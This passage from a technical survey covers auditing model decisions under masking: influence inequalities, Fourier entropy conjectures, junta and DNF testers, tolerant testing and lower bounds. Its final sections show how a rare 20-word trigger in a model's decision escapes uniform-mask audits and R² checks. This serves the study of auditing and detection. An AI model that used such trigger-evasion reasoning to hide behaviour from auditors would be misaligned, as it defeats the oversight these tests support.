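Both averages are over all masks, counting masks with the other answer as zero. For the two words, the right-hand side is 4 · (1/4 · 1/2) · (3/4 · 1) = 3/8, and the true influence of each word is 1/2.

Blanc and colleagues prove the inequality by pairing a "yes" mask x with a "no" mask y. For each pair, they find another "yes" mask z that tends to be close to y and agrees with it on the parts with the most weight in y's certificate. On average over random pairs, each part's influence limits how often y and z differ there. Because y and z have different answers, the parts where they differ must have a total weight of at least 1 in y's certificate. If each of these parts has little weight, there must be many of them, which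 requires large influences.

Finding suitable masks z is the hardest part. Blanc and colleagues start with the case where y is the exact opposite of x and look for a permutation of the "yes" masks that sends each x to its z. They write all the permutations as terms of a determinant, in which many terms cancel. They then use row operations to show that excluding permutations that break the agreement requirement doesn't change the lowest-order terms, so at least one suitable permutation remains.

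To apply the inequality to a probability, the proof uses a threshold near the probability's mean and considers the decision of whether the probability exceeds it. Dividing the probability's certificate at each mask by the distance to the threshold gives a certificate for this decision. These certificates are very large for masks whose probability is close to the threshold, but such masks add little to the averages. An older inequality that uses the largest certificate size would fail here. Averaging over thresholds then bounds the influences of the probability itself.

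The inequality has to include certificates for both answers. The tribes function is a counterexample to a proof Lovett and Zhang had proposed, which used certificates for only one answer. With 177 groups of eight parts, every "yes" has a certificate with a total weight of 8, yet each part has an influence of only 0.004. Certificates for "no" have a total weight of 177, because each group needs a weight of 1.

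### From influential parts to a tree of conjunctions

An auditor can build a decision tree by first asking whether the most influential part is visible. For each answer, they find the most influential remaining part and ask the same question about it, continuing until the output hardly varies. The answers on the way to each leaf form a conjunction, such as "part 4 is visible and part 1 is hidden". Every mask satisfies exactly one of these conjunctions.

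PSI illustrates influence with a function of four parts, where each x is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

f = 0.1 + 0.5·x₄ + 0.2·x₁x₂ + 0.1·x₃.

Its variance is 0.0725, and part 4 accounts for 0.0625 of it. A tree that splits only on part 4 predicts 0.2 if it is hidden and 0.7 if it is visible, with an R² of 0.86. Splitting next on part 1, and then on part 2 if part 1 is visible, gives six leaves and an R² of 0.97. The formula has only a constant and three AND terms, but the exact tree has 12 leaves because the terms add up, so the tree has to repeat the same splits in different branches.

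The theorem limits the depth of such a tree. Each question reduces the average total influence of what remains by exactly the influence of the part in question. The total is at most d/4 at the start, so the auditor can't keep finding influential parts for long. Turturean shows that

(2d)^8 / (ε^14 · δ^8)

questions are enough to predict the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of masks. For degree 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10^26 questions, far more than any input has parts.

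Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, obtain better exponents for an easier task. Their tree only has to predict whether the probability is above or below its mean, and it need not be right on masks where the probability differs from the mean by less than a quarter of the variance v. It needs at most a constant times d^6/v^5 questions. For degree 2 and v = 0.1, the bound is 6.4 million times the unknown constant.

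A tree of depth D can have 2^D leaves, so although each conjunction's length is at most a power of d, the number of conjunctions can be exponential in that power.

An older theorem by Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell gives a better limit on the number of terms. Blanc and colleagues quote it as showing that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 is ε-close, in mean squared error, to a junta on 2^O(d)/ε² parts. The junta needs only terms with at most d parts, so for fixed d and ε, the limit on the number of terms doesn't depend on input length. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, the limit for d = 3 and ε = 0.1 would be 800 parts and about 85 million terms. The 2026 theorem greatly improves the guaranteed influence, which used to shrink exponentially with d, but it doesn't lower the limit on the number of terms.

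The new theorem extends to masks that keep each part with any fixed probability p, because *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) shows that the uniform version implies the version for these masks. The guarantee weakens as p approaches 0 or 1.

### A small tail is not enough

A network's probability always lies between 0 and 1, but its exact degree as a polynomial is probably close to the number of parts. At best, we can show that its tail weight is small. Dropping the tail leaves a polynomial of low degree, but this polynomial may go below 0 or above 1, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

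For example, suppose an input has 100 parts and the model's output is

1/2 + (number of visible parts − 50)/20,

cut off at 0 and 1. The cut-offs matter on only 3.5% of uniform masks. The terms with two or more parts have about 1% of the variance, so dropping them gives an R² of about 0.99. But on the full input, the remaining terms add up to about 2.9, while the model's output is 1. The error is largest on the real input.

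A better proof can't fix this, because the theorem's conclusion is false for such functions. If we replace 50 by n/2 and 20 by 2√n, the same construction works for any number of parts n. The variance stays near 0.06 and the tail near 1% of the variance, but with 10,000 parts each part's influence is only about 0.000006.

Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell also proved that a function with values between −1 and 1 is close to a junta on 2^O(k) parts if its tail, the weight above degree k, is below roughly e^(−O(k² log k)), and that this condition is nearly the best possible. For decisions, Bourgain's theorem only requires a tail below about 1/√k. At k = 15, that is 0.26 before allowing for the error ε. The threshold for probabilities would be about 10^−265 if the constant in the exponent were 1, which is too small for any auditor to confirm by sampling masks.

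A bound on the error at every mask would be enough, but a measure of average error such as R² doesn't provide one. If a low-degree polynomial is within η of the model's probability on all 2^n masks, its values lie between −η and 1 + η, so we can shrink it slightly to fit between 0 and 1 and then apply the theorem.

### Two conjectures about the number of terms

A different approach is to measure how widely the Fourier weight is spread. The weights of a ±1 decision sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy:

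H = Σ F(T)² · log(1/F(T)²), over all sets T.

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. The decision about "never" and "fails" has four terms of weight 1/4, so its entropy is 2 bits.

When the entropy H is low, a short list of terms carries most of the weight. Paraashar and Saurabh (2026), in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations*, point out that terms with weight below 2^(−H/ε) together weigh at most ε, because each adds more than H/ε times its weight to the entropy. So at most 2^(H/ε) terms carry at least 1 − ε of the weight.

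In 1996, Friedgut and Kalai proposed the Fourier entropy–influence conjecture, that the entropy of any decision is at most a constant C times its total influence I. If it is true, 2^(C·I/ε) parity terms are enough for any decision, however long the input. Friedgut's junta theorem gives a weaker bound of 2^O(I²/ε²), because it leaves many subsets of the junta as candidate terms.

Mansour's conjecture is that if a decision is an OR of t conjunctions, then t^O(log(1/ε)) parity terms carry all but ε of its weight. This conjecture would follow from the entropy–influence conjecture, since the total influence of such a decision is at most a constant times log t.

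Both conjectures were still open in November 2026, when Paraashar and Saurabh described them. Mathematicians have proved the first for many special cases, including decisions that depend only on how many parts are visible. Shmalo (2026), in *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions*, proved it for every decision that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, as many credit scorecards do, with C below 8.937. González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026), in *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture*, proved it for several classes built from tribes functions and similar decisions. The best results for decisions in general come close to the first conjecture. One of them, by Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, implies that H is at most a constant times I · log(d + 1) for a decision of degree d.

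A proof of either conjecture might be of little use to an auditor. An example by Hod shows that C must be greater than 6.45. Even with C = 6.45, the limit for a decision with a total influence of 2 would be about 58 million terms for half of its weight and 2^129 terms for 90%.

Even if Mansour's conjecture is true, a simple decision can need a long list of terms. For example, the OR of ten separate pairs has ten conjunctions. Its 831 largest parity terms carry 90% of the total weight, but most of that weight is in the constant term, because the answer is nearly always "yes". Reaching an R² of 0.9 takes about 18,800 terms.

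Paraashar and Saurabh consider lists in which no two conjunctions can hold at once, such as the "yes" leaves of a decision tree. They prove that the entropy of such a list is at most a constant times the average length of the conjunction that holds, counting "no" masks as zero. They note that this doesn't prove Mansour's conjecture, because the conjunctions in an ordinary OR can overlap.

### A proved inequality that covers scores

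The entropy–influence conjecture is false for scores. González and colleagues give a counterexample with n single-part terms, each with weight 1/n. This is the average of n parts again, after subtracting the mean and rescaling. Its total influence is 1, but its entropy is log n, which grows without limit as n increases.

Xiao Han proved a weaker inequality for decisions, with an extra term that depends on the individual influences. Li and Han (2025), in *Strengthening Han's Fourier Entropy-Influence Inequality via an Information-Theoretic Proof*, extended it to scores and found the best constants. (This Han is Guangyue Han.) For any real-valued function whose mean squared output is 1,

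H ≤ I + Σ Inf_i · ln(1/Inf_i), over all parts i,

where Inf_i is the influence of part i and H is in nats. Any score that isn't always zero can be rescaled to meet the condition.

The proof draws a random set T, with probability equal to its Fourier weight, and reveals one part at a time whether it belongs to T. Part i belongs to T with probability Inf_i, so revealing this adds at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Inf_i. That entropy is at most Inf_i + Inf_i · ln(1/Inf_i), and summing these bounds over all parts gives the inequality. For the rescaled average, the bound is 1 + ln n and the true entropy is ln n.

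Suppose a score depends on eight parts, each with influence 0.1. The total influence is 0.8, and the other sum is 0.8 · ln 10 = 1.84, so the entropy is at most 2.64 nats. Then at most e^(2.64/0.5), or about 200, terms are needed to carry half of the weight. For 90% of the weight, the limit is e^(2.64/0.1), or about 3 × 10^11, which is uninformative because a function of eight parts has only 256 parity terms in total.

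The inequality itself is not to blame. The largest entropy that these influences allow is 2.60 nats, which a score reaches if each part belongs to T independently. The bound loses much more in the step from entropy to a number of terms:

| Share of the weight | Limit from entropy | Terms needed if parts are independent | Terms needed if 80% of the weight is on the constant and 20% is spread evenly over all 256 terms |
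|---|---|---|---|
| half | about 200 | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | about 3 × 10^11 | 26 | 128 |

The two scores in the table have the same eight influences, but one needs five times as many terms as the other to reach 90%. An auditor therefore can't work out the length of the list from the influences alone.

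## Junta testers: how many model calls it takes to confirm or reject dependence on few parts

Influences alone don't determine how long a list has to be, but an auditor can test directly whether a decision depends on only a few parts. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many evaluations it takes to tell whether a function has a property or is far from having it. Dependence on at most k parts is one of the most studied properties. The tests need only the model's outputs on chosen masks.

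### Checking a named set

To test a claim that ten particular words, the set T, determine a decision, an auditor can compare the model's answers on the paired masks described earlier, which agree on T and are random elsewhere. Blais (2010), in *Testing Juntas*, calls this the independence test. If the two answers differ with probability r, the decision is r-close to a function of T. If the answers match on all 300 pairs, which take 600 model calls, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the distance is at most 1%.

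The pairs can also show that T isn't sufficient. Any function of T gives both masks in a pair the same answer, so it is wrong on one of them whenever the model's answers differ. The distance from the decision to the nearest function of T is therefore at least r/2.

If 12 of 300 pairs differ, r is between about 2% and 7%, and the distance is between about 1% and 7%. The range for the distance can be narrower when r is larger. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) gives a lower limit on the distance that works out to (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. At r = 0.3, the distance is therefore between 0.18 and 0.3.

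Nadimpalli and Patel (2024), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, give a formula for the exact distance. With answers coded as ±1, it is

distance = ½ − ½ · (average size of the mean answer for each setting of T).

Estimating this distance takes many masks per setting, because small samples make T look better than it is. If T is useless for predicting a decision, the true distance is 50%, but 25 masks per setting give an estimate of about 42%.

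When the output is a score, half the mean squared difference between the two scores in a pair equals the mean squared error of the best possible function of T. This limits the R² of every list that uses only the parts in T. For the score of "never" and "fails", a list that mentions only "never" has a mean squared error of at least 5/8. The variance is 11/16, so its R² can't exceed 1/11. If the limit for a set of ten words is 0.6, an auditor who wants a higher R² needs more words.

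### Finding the parts

Often nobody has named a set, and the question is whether any set of k parts would do. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, answers it with a tester that works as follows:

1. Sort the parts at random into blocks, and start with an empty collection J of blocks.
2. Draw two random masks that agree on every part in J and are independent elsewhere.
3. If the model's answers differ, at least one of the parts on which the masks differ must matter. Use binary search to find a block that contains such a part, and add the block to J.
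4. Reject if J has more than k blocks. Otherwise, return to step 2, and accept after 12(k + 1)/ε pairs.

For example, take "Her acting never fails to impress", with each word as its own block. The decision is positive only if "never" and "fails" are both visible. Suppose the first mask shows "Her", "never", "fails" and "impress", and the second shows "acting", "never" and "to". The decision is positive for the first mask and negative for the second, and every word except "never" is visible in one mask and hidden in the other.

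For the binary search, we start from the first mask and give "Her" and "acting" their settings from the second. The answer is still positive, so the change must come from "fails", "to" or "impress". Next we hide "fails" as well, and the answer changes. These two extra calls show that "fails" matters.

In all later pairs, the two masked inputs either both keep "fails" or both mask it. A quarter of these pairs still get different answers, and the search then always ends at "never". After that, both inputs in every pair get the same answer. The tester has found two parts that affect the decision, so it rejects the decision for k = 1 and accepts it for k = 2.

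A k-junta has at most k blocks that matter, so the tester never rejects one. If the decision is ε-far from every k-junta and there are enough blocks, each pair reveals a new block with probability at least ε/2. Finding k + 1 of them takes at most 2(k + 1)/ε pairs on average. Blais allows six times as many, so the tester rejects such a decision with probability at least 2/3. Three independent runs would all accept it less than 4% of the time.

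The tester makes O(k log k + k/ε) model calls. This number doesn't depend on the length of the input, because the binary search runs over blocks, not parts. But Blais's proof uses 10^20 · k^9/ε^5 blocks, which is 10^39 for k = 10 and ε = 0.01. No input has that many parts, so an auditor may as well treat each part as a block. With 1,000 parts, each binary search then takes at most about ten calls.

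Blais's schedule for k = 10 and ε = 0.01 has 13,200 pairs, or 26,400 calls. An auditor can use fewer by stopping after a long enough run of matching pairs. J can have zero to ten parts, so there are at most 11 stages at which to stop. For 95% confidence in the result, whichever stage the auditor stops at, the run must be 537 pairs long. The whole procedure takes fewer than 12,000 calls even in the worst case, and it identifies the parts that determine the decision on at least 99% of masks.

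Blais's theorem also covers p-biased masks and classifiers with more than two possible answers. In principle it covers scores too, but then a change in the last decimal place counts as a different answer.

### What acceptance and rejection mean

A junta tester's guarantee covers only decisions that are exactly k-juntas and decisions that are ε-far from every k-junta. The tester may give either answer for anything in between. Acceptance is therefore evidence that the decision isn't ε-far from a k-junta, and rejection is evidence that it isn't exactly a k-junta.

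When Blais's tester rejects for k = 10, it provides a proof that the answer depends on more than ten parts. The proof consists of 11 pairs of masks. In each pair, changing a different part (or block) changes the answer. Anyone can check this with 22 model calls, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same mask. But some of these changes may occur on only a tiny fraction of masks, so the decision may still be very close to a function of ten parts.

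Acceptance also doesn't mean that the tester has found every part that matters. In a conjunction of k parts, for example, each part matters on only one in 2^(k−1) masks. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (2026) proves that the number of calls needed to identify all the relevant parts of a k-junta grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2), even on a quantum computer. Blais's tester needs fewer calls because it doesn't have to find parts that rarely matter.

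### Why networks need tolerant testing

In the transformers that Haris and colleagues measured, every token had some influence. If the same is true under masking, then no long document gives exactly a 10-junta, and a sensitive enough tester will reject every one. Suppose ten words determine a decision so well that only 0.5% of pairs differ. Those words predict the answer on at least 99.5% of masks, which most auditors would consider a success. But about 66 of the 13,200 pairs in Blais's schedule would differ, so the tester would almost certainly find an eleventh word and reject.

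Nadimpalli and Patel call the standard kind of testing "extremely brittle" for this reason. A tolerant tester instead uses two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. It accepts decisions that are ε₁-close to some k-junta and rejects those that are ε₂-far from every k-junta. Tolerant testing is essentially the same problem as estimating the distance to the nearest k-junta.

It is much harder. The table shows how the number of calls grows with k, up to constants and logarithmic factors, with the tolerant tester's thresholds held fixed.

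| Question | All masks chosen in advance | Masks chosen in response to earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly a k-junta, or ε-far from all of them? | k^1.5/ε | k/ε |
| Close to a k-junta, or far from all of them? | 2^√k | at most 2^(k^(1/3)) |

Choosing all the masks in advance allows the calls to run in parallel, as in SPEX. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) proved in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that an exact tester that does this needs at least k^1.5/ε calls, up to logarithmic factors. For tolerant testing, Chen, De and colleagues (2023) gave in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers* the first lower bound that grows faster than any power of k even when the two thresholds stay a fixed distance apart. Nadimpalli and Patel then found a tester whose number of calls matches that bound.

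Checking one set takes a few hundred pairs, but there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 parts out of 40, too many to check separately. For each set, the distance formula requires the average answer over masks that agree on the parts in that set. Nadimpalli and Patel estimate these averages for all the sets from the same calls. When there are 2k parts, they take a random mask, run the model on every mask that differs from it in at most about √k parts, and combine the answers using specially designed polynomials.

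A majority vote shows why a much smaller neighbourhood isn't enough. The two answers are equally common overall, but for most masks the vote isn't close, so changing far fewer than √k parts doesn't change the answer. A tester that checked only those nearby masks would report that the decision is constant.

### The link with learning conjunctions

The lower right entry in the table is due to Chen, Patel and Servedio. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing*, call it a breakthrough and explain that it came from connecting tolerant testing with agnostic learning, which means finding the rule of a given type that best fits the data, even if none fits perfectly.

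The rules in this problem are conjunctions. The statement "this mask has the same setting as mask x on every part of T" is also a conjunction, with one condition for each of the k parts of T. If the average answer over the masks that satisfy it is close to +1 or −1, the conjunction predicts the answer well. A decision is close to a junta on T if most conjunctions of this kind predict it well. Testing for juntas and learning from noisy data therefore both require comparing a huge number of conjunctions without checking them one at a time.

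The best methods for the two problems have also improved in the same way. Learning conjunctions over n parts went from about 2^√n steps to about 2^(n^(1/3)), and tolerant testing went from 2^√k calls to 2^(k^(1/3)).

We don't know whether this is the best possible. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) proves a lower bound of k^Ω(log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))) calls, which grows faster than any power of k only if the thresholds move closer together as k grows. Tal and Yuan point out that even for thresholds as far apart as 0.01 and 0.49, nobody has ruled out a tester that needs only polynomially many calls in k. They also prove that for some thresholds near ½, a polynomial number of quantum calls is enough, while every ordinary tester needs at least k^Ω(log k) calls. Making quantum calls would require running the model itself on a quantum computer.

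### Cheaper ways to allow for small influences

Some testers need fewer calls because they give a weaker guarantee. The tester in *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) needs only a polynomial number of calls to distinguish decisions close to a k-junta from decisions far from every junta on O(k/ε²) parts. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound would be 1,000 parts if the unknown constant were 1. Every decision about an input with 1,000 parts or fewer is a 1,000-junta, so an auditor would learn nothing from the tester accepting one.

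Iyer and colleagues also describe an earlier tester, by Blais and others, whose tolerance can be adjusted through a parameter ρ. It accepts decisions within ργ/16 of a k-junta and rejects those that are γ-far from every k-junta, using a number of calls proportional to 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)^k). For k = 20 and γ = 10%, increasing ρ from 1/20 to 1/2 raises the tolerance from 0.03% to 0.3% but takes about 37,600 times as many calls.

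An auditor can avoid the general problem, because finding one good set of ten words is enough to show that a decision is close to a 10-junta. The auditor can choose the words by any method, such as taking the most influential ones or those that appear most often in a SPEX list, and then check them on fresh pairs. If the check fails, a different set of ten might still work.

The auditor can rule out every set of ten words at once by finding 11 words that each flip the model's decision on more than a fraction 2ε of masks when toggled. Any set of ten leaves out at least one of these words. Toggling that word can't change the output of a function that depends only on the ten, so whenever it changes the model's decision, the function is wrong on one of the two masks. The function therefore disagrees with the model on more than a fraction ε of all masks. For example, if each of the 11 words flips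 the decision on at least 4% of masks, every function of ten words is wrong on at least 2%.

The two checks leave some cases unresolved. In the tribes function with 177 groups of eight parts, each part flips the decision on only about 0.4% of masks, so the second check can prove only a distance of 0.2% from any function of a few parts, although the true distance is far larger.

### Testing for few conjunctions

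A decision that depends on too many parts to be a small junta may still have a short list of patterns. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, explain a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2007. It can test whether a decision is an s-term DNF, an OR of at most s conjunctions.

The method can ignore long conjunctions because they rarely hold under uniform masks. With 50 conjunctions, dropping those with 13 or more parts changes the answer on at most 0.6% of masks. The remaining conjunctions depend on at most 600 parts in total, regardless of the input's length.

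The tester randomly sorts the parts into enough blocks that each probably contains at most one influential part. It finds the blocks that affect the output and then works out, for random masks, whether the influential part in each of these blocks is visible. This gives examples of a smaller function, and the tester searches for an OR of s conjunctions that fits them. The search can take exponential time but needs no further model calls. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best testers of this kind make Õ(s/ε) calls, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For 50 conjunctions and ε = 0.01, s/ε is 5,000.

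A test for a short OR of conjunctions comes closer to what an auditor wants to know than a junta test does, but neither test can replace the other. Bshouty and Haddad warn that a tester for one class of functions doesn't automatically work for a smaller class within it. For example, a decision may pass as a 20-junta and still be far from every OR of 50 conjunctions.

### Testing for few parity terms

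Gopalan, O'Donnell and others showed in 2011 how to test whether a yes/no decision has at most s parity terms. The number of calls is polynomial in s and 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the input. Like SPEX, their tester uses random combinations of parts to divide the 2^n Fourier coefficients into a manageable number of buckets. It then estimates the total weight in each bucket. If too many buckets have significant weight, the decision must have more than s terms.

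Counting works because a decision with few parity terms can't have very small ones. If a ±1 decision has s terms, with s at least 2, each term's coefficient is at least 2/s in size. The decision about "never" and "fails" has four terms, each of size 1/2. Scores have no such minimum, so a score with four large terms and a thousand tiny ones would be much harder to classify.

The tests for conjunctions and parity terms check for exact properties, so they are almost as intolerant as Blais's. Iyer and colleagues note that testers tolerate very small deviations if each mask is uniformly random. With 10,000 such masks, a test will miss a deviation on one mask in 100,000 about 90% of the time. This only helps networks that match a short list very closely.

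### When the masks come from somewhere else

Auditors usually draw their own masks, but sometimes the relevant masks come from real data, as when loan applicants leave fields of a form blank. The probability of each combination of blanks may be unknown. In distribution-free testing, the tester receives samples from this unknown distribution and can also run the model on any other mask it chooses. Each disagreement is weighted by the probability of the mask on which it occurs.

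Juntas are about as easy to test in this setting. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a tester that makes Õ(k/ε) calls, and *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (Zhang, 2019) gives one with the same bound that never rejects a true k-junta. Both testers choose masks based on earlier answers. A tester that fixes all its masks in advance would need at least about 2^(k/3) calls.

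The check of a named set T needs only a small change. The auditor takes a real pattern of blanks, redraws the fields outside T uniformly, and compares the model's answers on the two patterns, where r is the probability that they differ. Consider the function that gives each setting of T the model's more common answer under uniform redraws. Whenever the model disagrees with this function on a real pattern, a redraw changes the model's answer at least half the time. The function therefore disagrees with the model on at most a fraction 2r of real patterns. If 598 pairs all match, that fraction is at most 1% with 95% confidence. But a high r may come only from unrealistic redraws, so it doesn't prove that T is insufficient for real forms.

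Other properties become harder to test when the mask distribution is unknown. Under uniform masks, the number of calls needed to test whether a decision is a single conjunction doesn't depend on the number of parts n, but in the distribution-free setting it grows roughly as n^(1/3). *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by letting the tester abstain. If the masks are uniform, the tester must accept or reject. If they aren't, it may abstain, but it must still avoid wrong answers. For conjunctions, this takes only Õ(1/ε) calls. This would suit an auditor who receives masks and answers from a company and has no evidence that the masks are uniform beyond the company's claim.

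The approach doesn't work for every property. For example, a tester that may abstain still needs a number of calls exponential in a power of n to check whether revealing a part can ever change "yes" to "no".

### When the answer is rarely "yes"

Suppose a system flags a document only if ten particular words are all visible. Under uniform masks, this happens one time in 1,024, so always answering "no" is wrong on only 0.1% of masks. At ε = 1%, the system is therefore close to a 0-junta, and an auditor would learn nothing about the ten words if any of the uniform tests accepted it.

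Relative-error testing fixes this by dividing the number of disagreements by the number of masks on which the model answers "yes". A surrogate that always answers "no" now has an error of 100%. So does one that requires only nine of the ten words, because it answers "yes" on twice as many masks as the model. Testing only on masks where the model answers "yes" would miss the second surrogate's error, because that surrogate also answers "yes" on all of them.

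*Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that k-juntas are testable in this sense with O((k/ε) log(k/ε)) calls and samples, almost as few as in ordinary testing. The group's 2026 paper gives a tester for ORs of s conjunctions, with a number of calls polynomial in s and 1/ε. Long conjunctions may account for every "yes", so the tester can't drop them. It groups conjunctions that share most of their conditions and tests each group separately.

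These figures assume that the tester can get a random "yes" mask whenever it needs one. An auditor would have to find these masks first, which in the example above takes about 1,024 calls each, or around 307,000 calls for 300 masks. If the full document is flagged, hiding a few words at a time produces "yes" masks more quickly, but these aren't a uniform sample of all "yes" masks.

### What the lower bounds rule out

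The lower bounds for junta testing count model calls and hold even for a tester with unlimited computing power. They don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption about which problems are hard. Each proof constructs two kinds of decision that produce almost the same answers until the tester has made enough calls.

Chen and Patel compare two kinds of random decision on k + ℓ parts. In the first, a separate coin toss sets the answer for each mask. The second is also random, except that among the masks that share any one setting of a secret set of k parts, the number of "no" answers is always odd. To detect this, a tester has to try every mask that shares one such setting, including two that differ in exactly the other ℓ parts. With k = 100 and ℓ = 5, there are about 97 million possible secret sets, so a tester needs thousands of calls to have a good chance of trying such a pair.

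Few auditors would need to distinguish these decisions, because their distances from the nearest 100-junta are about 43.0% and 42.8%. The lower bound for masks chosen in advance is a bigger obstacle in practice. Bao and colleagues show that it applies even to distinguishing decisions within 1% of a k-junta from those at least 20% away.

Even so, these are worst-case results about arbitrary functions, and a trained network may be much easier to test. They also apply only to auditors who see nothing but the model's answers, not to those who can inspect its parameters. A tester that makes few calls can still be slow. Nadimpalli and Patel's tester, for example, takes time exponential in k.

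## Parity, majority and rare triggers: functions that defeat a short list

The lower bounds for junta testing rely on random decisions that nobody would build on purpose, but short lists and the tests for them can also fail on functions that take one sentence to describe. Parity depends on whether the number of visible parts is even or odd. Majority depends on whether more than half the parts are visible. A trigger responds only when every word in a particular set is visible.

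### Parity

Parity over all n parts is a single parity term with a coefficient of 1. Converting it to AND terms, as SPEX does with its results, gives every set S a coefficient of (−2)^|S|, so none of the 2^n coefficients is zero. With 20 parts, the largest coefficient is about a million. On the full input, the absolute values of the terms sum to 3^20, about 3.5 billion, but the terms cancel to leave an output of 1.

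Counting salient terms can make this function look sparse. With a cut-off at 5% of the largest coefficient, only the terms for sets of 16 or more parts are salient. They make up 6,196 of the 1,048,576 terms, or 0.6%, a smaller share than Ren and colleagues found in language models. But the list of 6,196 terms predicts 0 on the 99.4% of masks that show fewer than 16 parts. When exactly 16 are visible, it predicts 65,536, while the true output is 1. The inputs in Ren and colleagues' experiment had only ten parts. For a parity of ten parts, the salient share would be 38%, so their counts would have shown that the function isn't sparse.

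Toggling any part always changes parity's answer, so its total influence is n, the highest possible value. A few toggles are enough to suggest that a function behaves this way. Parity's noise stability is low, at 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 for n = 20 and ρ = 0.9.

Methods that search for small patterns find nothing in a parity function of 20 parts. If we fix the settings of any 19 parts, the average output is still zero, so a list whose terms each have fewer than 20 parts can't have an R² above zero. SPEX looks for terms of up to five parts at its usual settings, and ProxySPEX needs smaller patterns to build on. An auditor who used either would see that the list was useless, but not that a perfect list with one parity term exists.

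### Majority

A majority decision on 101 parts is "yes" (+1) if at least 51 are visible and "no" (−1) otherwise. Its AND expansion has a term for every set of 51 or more parts, which is half of all sets, or about 10^30. Writing it as an OR takes about 2 × 10^29 conjunctions of 51 parts each.

Toggling one part changes the answer only if the other 100 parts split evenly, which happens on 7.96% of masks. Because the decision is monotone, this probability equals the size of the part's Fourier coefficient. The total weight on single-part terms is therefore 101 · 0.0796² = 0.64. For large n, the probability of an even split is close to √(2/(πn)), so the weight approaches n · 2/(πn) = 2/π, or about 0.637.

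A surrogate made of single-part terms thus has an R² of 0.64, even though answering "yes" whenever it is above zero gets every mask right. The low R², which could suggest that the surrogate misses many patterns, comes entirely from the cut-off.

To find the noise stability, we can treat the numbers of visible parts in a mask and its noisy copy as two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ. Sheppard's formula gives the probability that they fall on opposite sides of the average as arccos(ρ)/π. The stability is therefore

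1 − 2·arccos(ρ)/π = (2/π)·arcsin(ρ) = (2/π)·(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …).

At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.71. Each parity term over k parts contributes its weight times ρ^k, so we can also read the weights off the series as 0.637 at degree 1, 0.106 at degree 3 and 0.048 at degree 5. For long inputs, the total weight from degree k upwards is roughly 0.51/√k, so halving it requires four times the degree. This tail weight is about 0.13 at degree 15 and still 0.05 at degree 100.

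No small set of parts can replace the full set. The best guess from j of the n parts is wrong on about arccos(√(j/n))/π of the masks. With 101 parts, the error is about 40% using ten of them and 25% using half. Reducing it to 10% takes about 91 parts.

Tail weight exposes this function, and so does the paired-mask check for any named set of ten parts. Total influence is much less helpful. It is 8.0 out of a possible 101 and grows only as √n. The earlier coin-toss decision on ten tokens scores about 5, so an auditor who sees a middling value can't tell whether the model pools evidence from the whole document or does something complicated with ten words.

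### A trigger of 20 words

The ten-word flag from the previous section becomes much harder to find when it is twice as long. Suppose a model refuses an application only if the application contains 20 particular words. The list for this model needs just a constant and one AND term, but it is hard to notice when the AND term is missing.

Under uniform masks, all 20 words are visible on only one mask in 1,048,576, so a surrogate that never refuses passes the 299-mask test 99.97% of the time and would pass a 10,000-mask test 99% of the time. Leaving out the trigger also barely changes R², lowering it by only about 0.0001 even if the trigger moves a score by ten standard deviations. Relative-error testing would catch the omission, but finding each mask on which the model refuses would take about a million calls.

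The chance of seeing the trigger depends almost entirely on how much the masks hide:

| Probability that a part stays visible | Masks on which the trigger fires | Masks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.1 million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,253 | 3,753 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 87 | 259 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 7 |

If the application contains all 20 words, one model call on the unmasked text is enough to detect the trigger, because a surrogate without it gets the real decision wrong. But masks can only hide words, so if any of the 20 is missing from the application, no choice of masks will reveal the trigger, and even a perfect list for that application gives no information about it.

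### Which tests expose which function

The table compares the three functions. All figures are for uniform masks except those in the last row.

| Measurement | Parity of 20 parts | Majority of 101 parts | Trigger of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total influence | 20 | 8.0 | 0.00004 |
| Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.72 | above 0.99999 |
| Weight on terms with 15 or more parts | 1 | 0.13 | below 0.0000001 |
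| Best R² with single-part terms | 0 | 0.64 | almost 0 |
| Error of the best constant answer | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| The same error when masks keep 95% of parts | 44% | almost 0 | 36% |

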